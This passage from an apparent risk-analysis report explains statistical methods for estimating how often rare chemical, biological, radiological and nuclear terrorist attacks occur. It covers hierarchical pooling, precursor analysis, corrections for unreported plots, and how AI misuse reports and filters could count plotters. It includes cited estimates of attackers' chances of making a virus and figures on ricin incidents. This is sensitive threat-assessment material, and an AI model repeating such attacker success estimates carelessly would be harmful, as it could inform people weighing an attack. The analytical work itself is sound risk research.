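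Much of the harm also came from how people used the survey. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it up to mid-2023, and classed 105 as uncritical. Of the 94 that quoted its figures, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Booker and colleagues want future surveys to choose a representative sample, test the questions first and record each expert's reasoning. In the original survey, that record would have shown whether the people who wrote 100% had reasons for that answer.

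A more ambitious remedy is to weight experts by how well they perform. The analyst asks each expert for ranges on "seed" questions whose answers are known or soon will be. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, that expert is overconfident and gets less weight. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extend a database of such exercises to 49 studies. They note that ignoring performance means assuming that differences between experts are luck, and they test this assumption by randomly scrambling the panels. Bier, in *Calibration of Expert Judgments in Counterterrorism Risk Assessment*, applied performance weighting to terrorism, where historical data are scarce.

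Seed questions on terrorism must be about things that happen often enough to have answers, such as the number of bombings in a country next year. Doing well on them shows that an expert knows the field and is honest about uncertainty, but the skill may not carry over to an attack that has never happened. The Active Site results are a reason for doubt, since the generalists predicted better than the specialists on a question in the specialists' own field. Weighting is therefore most useful for removing overconfident experts. To estimate the rate, the analyst can fit one prior to the weighted answers and another to the unweighted ones, and see whether the difference changes the decision.

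## Pooling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks

An analyst can also base the prior for one kind of attack on the record of other kinds, which is called pooling. No non-state group has ever set off a nuclear weapon, but several have attacked people with chemicals. If the same sort of people want both weapons, the chemical attacks are also evidence about the rate of nuclear attempts. The hard part is deciding how much weight to give them.

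### Three ways to treat four weapon types

Take an invented record of completed attacks over 50 years: three chemical, one biological, no radiological and no nuclear.

The simplest choice is to estimate a separate rate for each type. Dividing the counts by 50 years gives 0.06 chemical attacks a year, 0.02 biological, and zero for the other two. Giving each type its own noninformative prior avoids the zeros but raises the total. The Jeffreys prior adds half an event to each type, so the four estimates sum to 0.12 attacks a year, when the record contains only 0.08. Uniform priors give 0.16, twice the recorded rate, and a longer list of weapon types would raise the total further. Medical researchers who combine small trials similarly often add 0.5 to the counts of any trial without events, and *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (2018) reports that such simple fixes cause problems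 when events are rare.

At the other extreme, the analyst can assume the same rate for all four types. Four attacks in 200 type-years (four types times 50 years) gives a rate of 0.02 a year for each type. This keeps the total at 0.08 a year but makes a nuclear attack as likely as a chemical one, which hardly anybody believes. The record is too short to refute the assumption, because if all four types had a rate of 0.02, there would be a 28% chance that at least one of them had three or more attacks in 50 years.

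Partial pooling lies between these extremes. The analyst assumes that the four rates differ but come from a shared distribution, and estimates that distribution along with the rates.

### The hierarchical model

Write k_i for the number of attacks of type i and T_i for the years of observation. The model has three levels:

k_i ~ Poisson(λ_i × T_i)

λ_i ~ Gamma(a, b)

(a, b) ~ hyperprior

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution". The top line is the usual Poisson process for each type. The middle line describes how rates vary between types around a shared mean of a/b. The hyperprior is the analyst's prior for a and b. Statisticians call such a model hierarchical because the prior for the rates has its own prior.

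If a and b were known, each type would get the usual gamma-Poisson update, which makes its estimate a weighted average of its own record and the shared mean:

estimate for type i = Z_i × (k_i/T_i) + (1 − Z_i) × (a/b), where Z_i = T_i/(b + T_i)

The pull towards the shared mean is called shrinkage. It is weak for a type with a long record and strong when b is large. For a type with no attacks, the first term is zero and the estimate comes entirely from the shared mean, which the analyst estimates mostly from the types that have had attacks.

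But a and b are unknown, and the counts are the only data on them. Averaging the Poisson probability over all the rates that the gamma distribution allows gives the chance of each count:

P(k_i | a, b) = Γ(a + k_i)/(Γ(a) × k_i!) × (b/(b + T_i))^a × (T_i/(b + T_i))^k_i

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Multiplying the four probabilities by the hyperprior gives the posterior for a and b, up to a constant. The final estimate for each type averages its gamma posteriors over all values of a and b, weighted by the posterior for a and b. A common shortcut, empirical Bayes, uses only the best-fitting pair.

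### How much the nuclear estimate moves

In the invented record, the best-fitting shared mean is 0.02 a year. The table fixes the mean at this value, so that b = 50a, and varies the shape a. When a is high, the four types' rates all lie close to 0.02, and when it is low, most are tiny and a few are large.

| Assumption | Weight on a type's own record | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear, each | Chance of a nuclear attack in ten years |
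|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | 100% | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0 | 0% |
| Shape 0.3 | 77% | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.0046 | 4% |
| Shape 1 | 50% | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 9% |
| Shape 5 | 17% | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 15% |
| One common rate | 0% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 18% |

Raising the shape parameter from 0.3 to 5 increases the nuclear estimate 3.6-fold, from about one attack in 217 years to one in 60. The increase comes entirely from assuming that the attack types are more similar, since the record is the same. The biological estimate does not change because its own rate happens to equal the shared mean.

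The four counts cannot settle which shape is right. The best fit is a shape of about 1.25, which gives a nuclear rate of 0.011 a year, but the data favour it over 0.3 by odds of only 1.5 to 1, over 5 by 1.1 to 1, and over identical rates by 1.3 to 1. If an analyst starts with equal probabilities on shapes of 0.3, 1 and 5, the data change each probability by at most seven percentage points. Adding more types would help only slowly. Forty types with the same pattern of counts would favour 1.25 over 0.3 by about 42 to 1, but over 5 by only 3 to 1.

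The shared mean is also uncertain. Even if all four types had the same rate, four attacks in 200 type-years would give a two-sided 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.051 attacks per type per year.

In the table, the four estimates add up to 0.08 for every shape, so pooling only moves expected attacks from one type to another. This has a large effect on expected deaths. If a chemical attack kills 10 people and a nuclear attack kills 100,000 (these figures are also invented), then with shape 0.3, chemical attacks cause about half a death a year and nuclear attacks cause 460. With shape 5, they cause 0.3 and 1,670. Nearly all of the expected deaths come from nuclear attacks, a type with no attacks in the data, and their estimated rate depends most on the assumed shape.

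### Lessons from power plants and railways

Reliability engineers routinely pool data, because a single plant may never have had a particular failure while the industry has had many. In *Estimating rate of occurrence of rare events with empirical bayes*, Quigley, Bedford and Walls (2007) studied rare events on a railway and found that noninformative priors can be overly conservative. They offer pooling as an unbiased alternative. In the United States, Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) compiled industry-average figures for commercial nuclear plants, and the regulator's risk models use the resulting gamma distributions as inputs.

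Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, give an example with 23 sources of data on plants losing their outside power supply. The sources recorded 29 events in about 330 years, and eight of them recorded none. The best-fitting gamma distribution has a shape of 2.1 and b = 23 years, with a mean of 0.09 events a year. For a source with no events in 26 years, the formula above gives an estimate of about 0.043 a year, or one in 23 years. For a source with five events in 21.5 years, it lowers the estimate from 0.23 to 0.16. When Kelly and Atwood replaced the gamma distribution with a lognormal one, the mean rose only from 0.09 to 0.10.

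The other example, failures of digital control equipment, is closer to the problem of pooling weapon types because rates differed enormously between sources. The mean rate was 0.09 with a gamma distribution and 1.1, about twelve times as high, with a lognormal distribution and a wide hyperprior. The median changed much less, from 0.011 to 0.007. To fit these data, the gamma distribution needed a shape of 0.24, which puts much of the probability near zero and makes the mean too low. The lognormal mean was too high. It lay above the distribution's own 95th percentile because a small probability of enormous rates dominated the average.

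Kelly and Atwood suggest that the median may then be more representative than the mean, but expected harm depends on the mean. It is better to cap the rates, because a distribution that gives weight to ten nuclear attacks a year contradicts common knowledge.

Pooling also improves estimates only on average. *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques* (2020) compared several methods on nuclear plant data and found that improvement cannot be guaranteed for every plant. A regulator concerned with the whole industry may accept that. But one type of weapon can account for nearly all the harm, so a better average across the four types is of little use if the nuclear estimate gets worse.

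Quigley and Revie avoid the question of similarity by working from a single record, so an analyst who used their method on the nuclear record would get the same answer whether there had been three chemical attacks or 300. They consider the probability that a future sample of the same size would contain no more events than the present one, and choose their estimate by a minimax rule, which minimizes the worst possible error. They argue that three standard methods for an empty record are too pessimistic. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, also call upper limits and noninformative priors pessimistic, but they use data from similar equipment instead and find that this often gives more accurate results.

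Pooling requires that at least some of the attack types in the pool have occurred. Xiao and Xie, in *A Shrinkage Approach for Failure Rate Estimation of Rare Events*, develop their method for groups of systems in which at least some have failed. If an analyst pooled only attacks that have never happened, the best-fitting shared mean would be zero.

The choice of events to pool also affects the estimate. Quigley, Bedford and Walls, in *Empirical Bayes Estimates of Development Reliability for One Shot Devices*, warn that someone could lower an estimate by adding events that are far rarer than the rest. An analyst could do this unintentionally by splitting biological weapons into toxins and living agents. If the one biological attack in the invented data used a toxin, the pool would then have five types, three of them without an attack, and the shared mean would fall from 0.020 to 0.016. The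 nuclear estimate would drop from 0.010 to 0.0089 with shape 1, and from 0.017 to 0.014 with shape 5. If the analyst instead kept biological weapons together and left out radiological weapons, the nuclear estimate with shape 1 would rise to 0.0114.

### Are the four types interchangeable?

The middle line of the model treats the types as "exchangeable", which means that an analyst who had not yet seen the counts would have no reason to expect a higher rate for one type than for another, though the actual rates may differ.

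The best argument for pooling is that attackers often consider more than one type of weapon. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a University of Maryland database of 593 events since 1990 in which violent non-state actors used or pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 51 of them, the plotters explored both chemical and biological agents. By his percentages, that is about 39% of the events involving a biological agent and 11% of those involving a chemical one. A companion database covers 541 individuals, of whom 416 pursued or used chemical agents and 245 biological ones, so at least 120 must have been linked to both. Some belonged to groups such as Aum Shinrikyo that tried both, so the 120 are not independent cases.

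People also move between these weapons and conventional ones. Binder counts 32 abandoned plots, 12 of which led to a conventional plot. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell gave up a chemical attack, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to a chemical plan. If switching were enough to justify pooling, bombs would belong in the pool too, and the shared mean would be far higher.

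This overlap conflicts with the model's assumption that the counts are independent once the rates are given. If one group carried out both the biological attack and one of the chemical attacks in the invented record, the four attacks represent only three decisions to use such weapons, and the analyst has less evidence than four independent attacks would provide.

One argument against pooling is that these weapons require different materials and skills. Many toxic chemicals have everyday uses. Binder describes a criminal group in Hawaii, with links to a pest-control company, that released a fumigation chemical in nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017. A nuclear explosive needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and the public can't buy. A lack of skill also rules out some weapons but only limits the use of others. Binder finds that non-state attackers generally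 lack significant chemical or biological expertise, and that sophisticated biological work is extremely uncommon and confined to criminal insiders.

The attackers differ as well. At least 43% of the attacks in Binder's database took place amid an active insurgency, where armed groups used chemicals as battlefield weapons. He finds very little sign that insurgents have seriously pursued biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and attributes this to limited technical resources and perhaps to their judgement of the weapons' value. Insurgents' chemical attacks are therefore weak evidence about the nuclear rate. If insurgents carried out two of the three chemical attacks in the invented record, excluding those two from the pool lowers the nuclear estimate with shape 1 from 0.010 to 0.0067.

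Deaths per attack also differ, which matters for the attempt rate because attackers choose weapons partly for what they can do. The 284 attacks and attempted attacks in the database caused 546 known deaths from the agents themselves, fewer than two per attack, though Binder expects the true number to be higher. A nuclear explosion in a city could kill tens of thousands. A group that wants to destroy a city may have little in common with one that wants to frighten shoppers.

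On balance, the four types are not interchangeable. Even before seeing any counts, anyone would expect fewer nuclear attacks than chemical ones. The attackers' motives overlap enough to justify pooling them to some extent, particularly for chemical and biological weapons, but shared motives do not make a nuclear bomb any easier to build.

### Published models of these attacks

No published study appears to have estimated yearly rates for the four types with a hierarchical model of the kind described here. The nearest work pools all the types or addresses a different question. Mohtadi (2009) models the size of large terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006 using about 26,000 observations. It treats chemical, biological and radionuclear weapons as a single class, which amounts to complete pooling, and compares that class with conventional weapons.

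Coyle, at Georgia Tech, fits regression models to the targets of nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical terrorism, and separately simulates 30 years of incidents from the historical data. Clark and Guarrieri (2020), in *Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process*, follow plots from stage to stage. They start with an adversary that intends to pursue an unconventional weapon, and ask which agent it pursues, how likely it is to acquire or deploy one, and when it is most likely to give up or be caught. They find correlations between the type of perpetrator, the type of weapon and the outcome. Their model starts after someone has decided to try, so it cannot estimate how often people make that decision. The correlations are, however, further evidence against treating the weapon types alike.

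### Building the differences into the model

One remedy is to give each type its own expected rate, based on features such as the difficulty of getting materials. The shared mean a/b then becomes a separate mean for each type:

mean_i = exp(β₀ + β₁ × x_i)

where x_i is the difficulty of type i, β₀ sets the general level and β₁ the effect of difficulty. Features used in this way are called covariates. Four types cannot support reliable estimates of β₀, β₁ and the shape all at once, so β₁ has to come from outside the record. Suppose an analyst judges a nuclear attack to be a tenth as likely as each of the others, and sets the means so that the model still expects four attacks in 50 years. The nuclear estimate is then 0.0018 a year with shape 0.3, 0.0023 with shape 1 and 0.0025 with shape 5. The shape now matters 1.4-fold instead of 3.6-fold. In exchange, the estimate rests on the judgement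 of one-tenth, which is at least easier for a specialist to dispute than a gamma shape.

Another remedy is a weakly informative prior on the spread between types, one that rules out only absurd values. To choose it, the analyst needs to know how much the types' rates would differ at a given spread. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 5, a type at the 95th percentile has a rate about five times that of a type at the 5th. With shape 1 the ratio is 58, and with shape 0.3 it is about 40,000. For a lognormal distribution, the ratio is exp(3.29σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate. Kelly and Atwood note that σ = 1.4 corresponds to a ratio of 100. They use a uniform hyperprior on σ from 0 to 5, which puts half its probability on ratios above 3,700. With many sources the data can correct such a hyperprior, but with four types it would largely determine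 the result.

Two analysts who disagree about the shape can still reach fairly similar estimates. Suppose one assigns probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40% to shapes of 0.3, 1 and 5, and the other assigns 60%, 30% and 10%. With the shared mean held at 0.02, their estimates of the nuclear attempt rate after seeing the record are 0.012 and 0.008 a year. Averaging over several shapes has reduced the disagreement to a factor of 1.5, but almost none of the agreement comes from the data.

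Some analysts will think that one type of attack may be impossible for anyone to carry out. Drug safety researchers face a similar problem, since some drugs cannot cause some side effects. The method in *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) pools medically related side effects and lets each rate be either exactly zero or a draw from a gamma distribution. If each type in the invented record starts with an even chance of being impossible, and otherwise has a rate drawn from a gamma distribution with shape 1 and a mean of 0.04, the record raises the probability that nuclear attacks are impossible to 75%, and their estimated rate falls from 0.010 to 0.0033. A large table of drugs and side effects contains enough zeros to estimate how many reflect side effects that a drug cannot cause. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*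 (2026) describes a method that starts with as many as 100 gamma distributions and discards those the data do not need. Four attack types, two of them with empty records, are too few for similar estimates, so the even chance remains an assumption.

The most useful remedy is to pool only the part of the rate that the weapon types plausibly share. The rate of completed attacks is again the attempt rate times q, the chance that an attempt is completed. The overlap between weapons suggests that the intent behind attempts is partly shared, but q depends on feasibility, which is specific to each weapon. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 50 years contained 12 chemical attempts, five biological, two radiological and one nuclear. The shared mean is 0.1 attempts a year per weapon type, and with shape 1 the nuclear attempt rate is 2/60, or one every 30 years. Varying the shape from 0.3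 to 5 changes this estimate by a factor of 2.4, less than before, because there are more events and the nuclear count is no longer zero.

The chance q for nuclear weapons then has to come from a step-by-step analysis. Bunn's illustrative figure of 5.6% gives one nuclear attack in about 540 years. Mueller's argument that a group would succeed about once in a million attempts gives one in 30 million years. Pooling the completed attacks directly with shape 1 gave one in 100 years, which is more frequent than even Bunn's figure implies. Separating intent from feasibility makes the range of estimates much wider, but it shows that the disagreement is about how hard the weapon is to acquire and build.

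Plotters tend to avoid weapons they expect to fail with, so intent and feasibility are not fully separable. Nuclear attempts are rare partly because nuclear attacks are hard, so raising the estimated nuclear attempt rate towards the chemical one can still exaggerate it. An analyst can instead estimate how often any group sets out to get one of the four weapons, then multiply by the share of groups that choose each type. Clark and Guarrieri model that choice. If the weapons became easier to make, the analyst would have to revise the shares as well as the chances of success, since groups that now settle for chemical weapons might choose another type.

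## Inferring the rate from acquisition attempts and other precursor events

Estimating how often people try to attack, and then how often a try becomes an attack, is one form of precursor analysis. A precursor event is an earlier or lesser event on the way to a catastrophic attack, such as a failed effort to acquire a weapon. The general formula is

rate of attacks = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes an attack

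Precursors are far more common than catastrophes, so an analyst can count them. The hard part is the second factor.

### Near-accidents at nuclear plants

The best-known version of the method comes from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after a review group recommended using operating data to estimate the chance of severe damage to a reactor core. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the start to that summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The programme's main aim was to estimate the combined risk from all US nuclear plants.

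NRC staff read the reports that plant operators file when equipment fails or something else goes wrong. They then map the failures onto the accident sequences in a risk model and calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already failed (NRC 1999). An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million.

In 2002, for example, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel head of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The lining held, and there was no accident. In a preliminary analysis, NRC staff classed the conditions as a potential "significant" precursor, a label for events with at least a one-in-1,000 chance of core damage.

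Adding up each precursor's chance of leading to an accident and dividing by the exposure gives an accident rate. Suppose reactors run for 1,000 reactor-years and have five precursors, one with a 1-in-100 chance of core damage, two with 1 in 1,000 and two with 1 in 10,000. The chances add up to 0.0122, so the estimated rate is about 1.2 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, even though no accident has happened. Over 80% of that estimate comes from the one precursor with a 1-in-100 chance.

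The method works because the chance that a precursor would lead to disaster is estimated from separate data. Engineers know how often backup pumps fail to start because operators have started them many thousands of times. Nobody has comparable data on how often a terrorist group with a dangerous pathogen would manage to start an epidemic.

### What the weapons database counts

The closest equivalent to the NRC's list is the University of Maryland's database of violent non-state actors, the source of Binder's figures on overlapping weapons. Righetti uses the database to estimate how often terrorists succeed in obtaining a weapon.

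| Cases | Attempts | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Individuals, any of these weapons | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Biological, any attacker | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Individuals, biological | 48 | 10 | 21% |

The database starts in 1990, relies entirely on public sources and leaves out accidents, state-directed attacks and purely criminal acts. It does not require at least one month's effort, so many of its 581 cases would not meet Righetti's definition of an attempt.

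The total has since risen slightly. Binder gives 593 events up to 2024, of which about 132 involved a biological agent. In 2018, NDU Press put the total at more than 517. Some of the growth comes from old cases, because the university's researchers also search for events they missed in earlier years.

In the table, "successful" probably means that someone used or tried to use a weapon, not that someone obtained one. Binder counts 284 attacks or attempted attacks among the 593 events (48%) and 28 among the biological events (21%), very close to Righetti's 263 (45%) and 26 (20%). In his breakdown by ideology, Binder also labels the share of events that were attacks as "success". If Righetti uses "successful" this way, a plotter who obtained a toxin and was arrested the next day counts as a failure, and the share of plotters who obtained a weapon is higher than the table suggests.

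Even as a measure of attempted use, the share depends heavily on which plots become public. In Binder's breakdown, all 22 events by anti-abortion extremists were attacks, compared with two of the 22 by right-wing extremists. The likely reason is that newspapers never reported the failed plans of anti-abortion extremists, while the police publicised many right-wing plots that they had stopped.

The biological events are also a poor match for the running example. About half involved toxins, and Binder finds no biological attack or attempted attack with anything other than a toxin since 2011. He argues that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. That is a good reason to study them closely, but counting them is of limited help in estimating the attack rate.

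### Why failed attempts do not lower the bound

Suppose an analyst has recorded N precursors in T years, none of which became a catastrophe. The precursor rate is N/T. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe is 3/N. Multiplying the two gives

(N/T) × (3/N) = 3/T

N cancels, leaving exactly the bound that the analyst would have had without counting any precursors.

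Righetti's database lists 130 biological events from 1990 to 2024, none of which started an epidemic. That is 3.7 events a year, each with at most a 2.3% chance of starting an epidemic, which gives at most 0.086 epidemics a year, or 3/35. This bound is looser than the 0.06 a year from the running example because the database covers 35 years instead of 50. If it listed 1,300 failed events over the same period, the estimated attempt rate would be ten times higher and the bound on the chance of success ten times lower, so the bound on epidemics would still be 0.086 a year.

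Using a prior instead of a bound doesn't avoid the problem. Laplace's rule gives the next precursor a 1/(N + 2) chance of becoming a catastrophe. Multiplying this by the precursor rate, N/T, gives almost exactly 1/T, the same mean rate that a uniform prior gives for a record with no catastrophes.

If precursors follow a Poisson process with rate μ and each becomes a catastrophe with probability q, the failures form their own Poisson process with rate μ(1 − q), independent of the catastrophes. An analyst therefore learns nothing about the rate of catastrophes from the number of failures without some other evidence about q.

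Precursors can help a great deal when outside evidence limits the chance that each one leads to a catastrophe. Righetti's 13 cases of individuals who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024 come to 0.41 a year. Because none caused an epidemic, the record alone bounds the chance that such a case ends in one at 3/13, or 23%, and the rate of epidemics at 9.4% a year. If laboratory studies showed that the chance was at most 1%, the bound on the rate would fall to about 0.4% a year, or 0.65% after allowing for chance variation in the count of 13. That improvement would come entirely from the laboratory evidence. Outside evidence helps only if it puts the chance below 3/N, where N is the number of precursor cases. Evidence that the chance was below 50% would not help here, because the 13 failures already show that it is probably lower than that.

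Righetti gets his outside evidence from expert surveys, laboratory skill and the history of natural outbreaks. For someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology, he puts the chance of making a virus at 20%, the chance of overcoming practical obstacles such as the police at 65%, and the chance that a release then kills at least 10,000 people at 20%. These multiply to 2.6%. For science graduates the figures are 1%, 26% and 20%, which multiply to 0.05%. Most of the fifty-fold difference between the two groups comes from the chance of making a virus, on which the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly.

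### How many attempts the zero allows

The empty record in the running example limits only the product of the attempt rate λ and the chance p that an attempt reaches a release:

λ × p ≤ 0.06 a year

If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 1%, there could be six attempts a year, or 300 over the 50 years. If p is 0.1%, there could be 60 a year. Having no recorded release of a contagious pathogen is as compatible with many people trying and failing as with hardly anyone trying, although an official who hears that nobody has ever released one might conclude that attempts are rare.

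The two explanations have very different implications for AI. If hardly anyone tries, an AI system that helps attackers has few people to help. If hundreds have tried and lacked only the skill, better advice could produce attacks quickly. Suppose six people a year make an attempt and AI raises their chance of reaching a release from 1% to 7%. Releases would rise from 0.06 to 0.42 a year, or about one every two and a half years. Fifty years without a release before AI cannot rule this out, because the bound on the new rate is the old bound multiplied by p₁/p₀, the ratio of the new chance of success to the old.

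Precursor counts can lower the upper limit of this range. At 60 attempts a year there would have been 3,000 in 50 years, but public sources record far fewer serious attempts with contagious pathogens. Either the rate was much lower or almost all of the attempts went unnoticed. The size of the reduction an analyst can justify therefore depends on the share of attempts that become public.

### How the number of steps sets the prior

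An analyst with no data on the chance of success may try to build it from steps, such as acquiring materials, making the weapon and releasing it. If the analyst knows nothing about any of the steps, it seems natural to give each one an independent uniform prior. Each step then has an average chance of 50%, and because the steps are independent, the average for k steps is

(1/2)^k

An analyst who divides the attack into two steps gets a 25% chance that an attempt succeeds, while one who divides the same attack into five gets about 3%. Assuming one attempt a year, the first would expect a success about every four years and the second about every 32, only because they described the attack in different detail.

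Data reduce the difference slowly. The last two columns of this table show the average chance of success after 10 or 130 failed attempts, when the analyst knows that each attempt failed but not at which step.

| Steps | Average before any data | Median before any data | Average after 10 failures | Average after 130 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.76% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 5.8% | 0.62% |
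| 5 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.29% |

The one-step estimate starts sixteen times as high as the five-step estimate. After ten failures it is about five times as high, and after 130 it is still 2.6 times as high.

Reliability engineers face the same problem when they estimate how often a system with several components will work. They can update a prior for each component with that component's test results and then combine the updated estimates, or they can combine the priors first and update the combined prior with the results for the whole system. The two methods usually give different answers from the same tests, and engineers call the difference aggregation error. Perfect aggregation, where the answers match, happens only with particular priors.

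A two-step attack shows what those priors look like. The beta distribution is a common prior for a probability. Beta(a, b) behaves like an imagined record of a successes and b failures, with an average of a/(a + b), and Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior. An analyst who wants a uniform prior on the chance of getting through both steps can give the first step Beta(1.5, 0.5) and the second Beta(1, 0.5). Their averages are 3/4 and 2/3, which multiply to 1/2. For five steps, the averages run from 90% for the first step down to 83% for the last. Someone ignorant about the whole attack would therefore have to expect each step to be quite likely to succeed.

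Suppose that ten attempts have all failed. With the matched priors, the average chance of success is 1/12, or 8.3%, whether the attempts failed at the first step or the second. With separate uniform priors, it is 4.2% if all ten failed at the first step and 7.6% if all ten failed at the second. When the step priors agree with the prior for the whole attack, recording where each attempt failed doesn't change the estimate, for much the same reason that N cancelled in the bound. Breaking an attack into steps therefore helps only when the analyst has specific information about one of the steps.

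A uniform prior on the whole attack is not a good choice either, since nobody thinks that an untrained person has even odds of starting an epidemic. But an analyst can see that this prior is unreasonable and change it. With separate priors on five steps, each one can look harmless, so it is harder to notice what they imply about the whole attack. Multiplying them together before adding any data lets the analyst check whether the result is believable.

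The estimated chance of success depends on how many steps the analyst counts, even when the analyst borrows the failure rates from another field. Righetti lists four practical obstacles and gives each a failure rate of about 30%, taken from a method for estimating human error in novel, complex tasks. The chance of overcoming all four is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If he had divided the same work into eight tasks with the same failure rate, the chance would have been about 6%.

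The steps, like Mueller's hurdles, are not independent. Anterola and colleagues define the chance at each stage as conditional on success at all earlier stages, which makes the product exact. But the analyst then has to estimate less familiar quantities, such as how well someone who has already made a virus would avoid the police. For this, Righetti starts from about 20% for novices in general and adjusts upwards. He gives the adjusted figure as 50% in his text but uses 26% in his table. Using 50% would roughly double the estimated number of successful novices.

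A single figure for each step can make the chance of success too low if attackers have several ways past an obstacle. For a stage with independent routes that each have a chance r₁, r₂ and so on, and an attacker who can try them all, the chance of getting through is

1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

With three routes at 20% each, the combined probability is 49%, so an analyst who considered only one route would underestimate it by more than a factor of two. Anterola and colleagues make this point about acquiring materials and about delivery. Adding steps lowers the product and adding routes raises it, so an analyst can get almost any answer by listing one more carefully than the other.

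### Correcting for attempts that nobody reports

Nuclear plants have to report their failures, but terrorists hide theirs. Nor do the police have to publicise every plot they stop. Righetti notes that US state and local police have no obligation to report ideological crimes that they have dealt with themselves. If the public learns of a fraction d of attempts, then N known attempts in T years imply a rate of

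λ = N/(d × T)

Righetti's example is ricin, a toxin that people have repeatedly sent through the post. He counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he spoke to felt strongly that the true figure was more than ten a year, over 30 times as high. If they are right, d is about 3%.

Some of the missing cases are public. Binder describes a separate database of 71 criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. By his percentages, about 29 of them involved a biological agent, and about 20 of those involved ricin. If 62% of the ricin events were in the United States, as in the criminal database overall, about 12 happened there in roughly a decade. That is about one a year, three or four times Righetti's public count. The criminal events missing from the main database include four of the five toxin attacks that have targeted the US president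 since 2012. A wider search of public sources would therefore close part of the gap between 0.3 and ten.

The specialists may also have counted people who never made a serious attempt. Righetti reports their figure as an "intention rate", which could include people who looked up ricin and gave up within a day. If half of the ten would fail a one-month threshold, d for serious attempts is 6% rather than 3%.

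Coverage also varies by country. The United States accounts for 125 of Binder's 593 events, or 21%, with a little over 4% of the world's population. If every country had the US rate per person, there would have been about 2,800 events, of which the database would hold about a fifth. Binder considers American transparency a likelier explanation than an unusual number of American attackers, at least for the people in his companion database. The one-fifth figure is only a rough guide, because the true US rate may be higher than other countries' and the US count is also incomplete.

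Using one d for every kind of event can distort the estimate, because the public is much more likely to hear of an attack than of an abandoned plan. If all 26 successful biological events in Righetti's table became public but only 3% of failures did, the 104 known failures would imply about 3,470 failures in total, and so about 3,490 attempts. The chance of success would then be 26 in 3,490, or 0.7%, rather than the 20% seen among known events. If the analyst corrected the number of attempts but kept the 20%, the model would produce about 700 successes instead of 26, which is 27 times too many.

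With both corrections made, hidden failures do not change the risk before AI, but they can change how much risk AI adds. If AI doubles everyone's chance of success, there are 26 extra successes whether there are 130 attempts or 3,490. If AI adds five percentage points to everyone's chance, there are about 7 extra successes with 130 attempts and 175 with 3,490. Righetti's scenario is closer to the second kind, since he defines his laboratory threshold as a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus. For uplift of that kind, an analyst needs to know how many people are trying and failing undetected.

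His rates can be checked against his 13 cases. Multiplying his attempt rate for each group by the size of the group gives 0.045 attempts a year by people with biology doctorates, 0.6 by science graduates and 2 by everyone else, or about 2.6 a year in total. Over the 32 years that the cases cover, that would be about 85 attempts. If his rates are right, the database contains at most 15% of the attempts, and probably less, because most of the 13 people were not trying to cause an epidemic. That is plausible given the ricin figures, but it means that his rates depend on a correction for at least 72 people whom nobody has identified.

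An analyst who is unsure of d should average 1/d, not d. If d is equally likely to be 3% or 30%, averaging 1/d multiplies the count by about 18, while dividing by the average d of 16.5% multiplies it by only about six. The 3% possibility accounts for most of the expected harm, just as the higher possible rates do when the attempt rate itself is uncertain.

### Counts from AI companies

AI developers can see some attempts that the police never hear about, because a plotter may ask a chatbot for help long before ordering any materials. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both published reports on misuse of their systems. These reports mainly describe selected cases, such as fraud, hacking and propaganda, to explain the methods people used. Selected cases cannot provide a rate, because readers do not know how many similar cases the company left out.

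A company's misuse report would give a usable count only if it also stated what the company counted as an attempt, how many users it monitored and for how long, and what share of real attempts its monitoring would catch. Companies would also need to compare their lists of banned users, since a person banned by one can open an account with another.

Even a complete count of banned accounts would be hard to interpret. Suppose that a company has 100 million users, ten of whom are seriously planning a biological attack, and that its automated filter catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. The filter would flag nine plotters and about 10,000 innocent users, such as students, novelists and worried parents. The total would mostly reflect the filter's error rate. If the company changed the filter the next year so that it flagged fewer innocent users, the total could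 halve with no change in the number of plotters.

The company could have investigators review a random sample of the flagged accounts. In a sample of 1,000, they would expect to find about one plotter and might well find none. If they found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3%, or about 30 plotters among all the flagged accounts, which is three times the true number on the service. Reviewing every account would be better, but investigators would still have to judge from conversations alone whether someone would put in a month of work.

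Such counts would also cover only the period since attackers have had AI. An analyst comparing risk with and without AI also needs the earlier attempt rate, and the companies have no records from before their systems existed. Their data would be most useful for tracking change. If a company applied the same filter and review each year, a steady rise in confirmed plotters per million users would suggest that attempts were increasing, even if nobody knew what share the filter missed.

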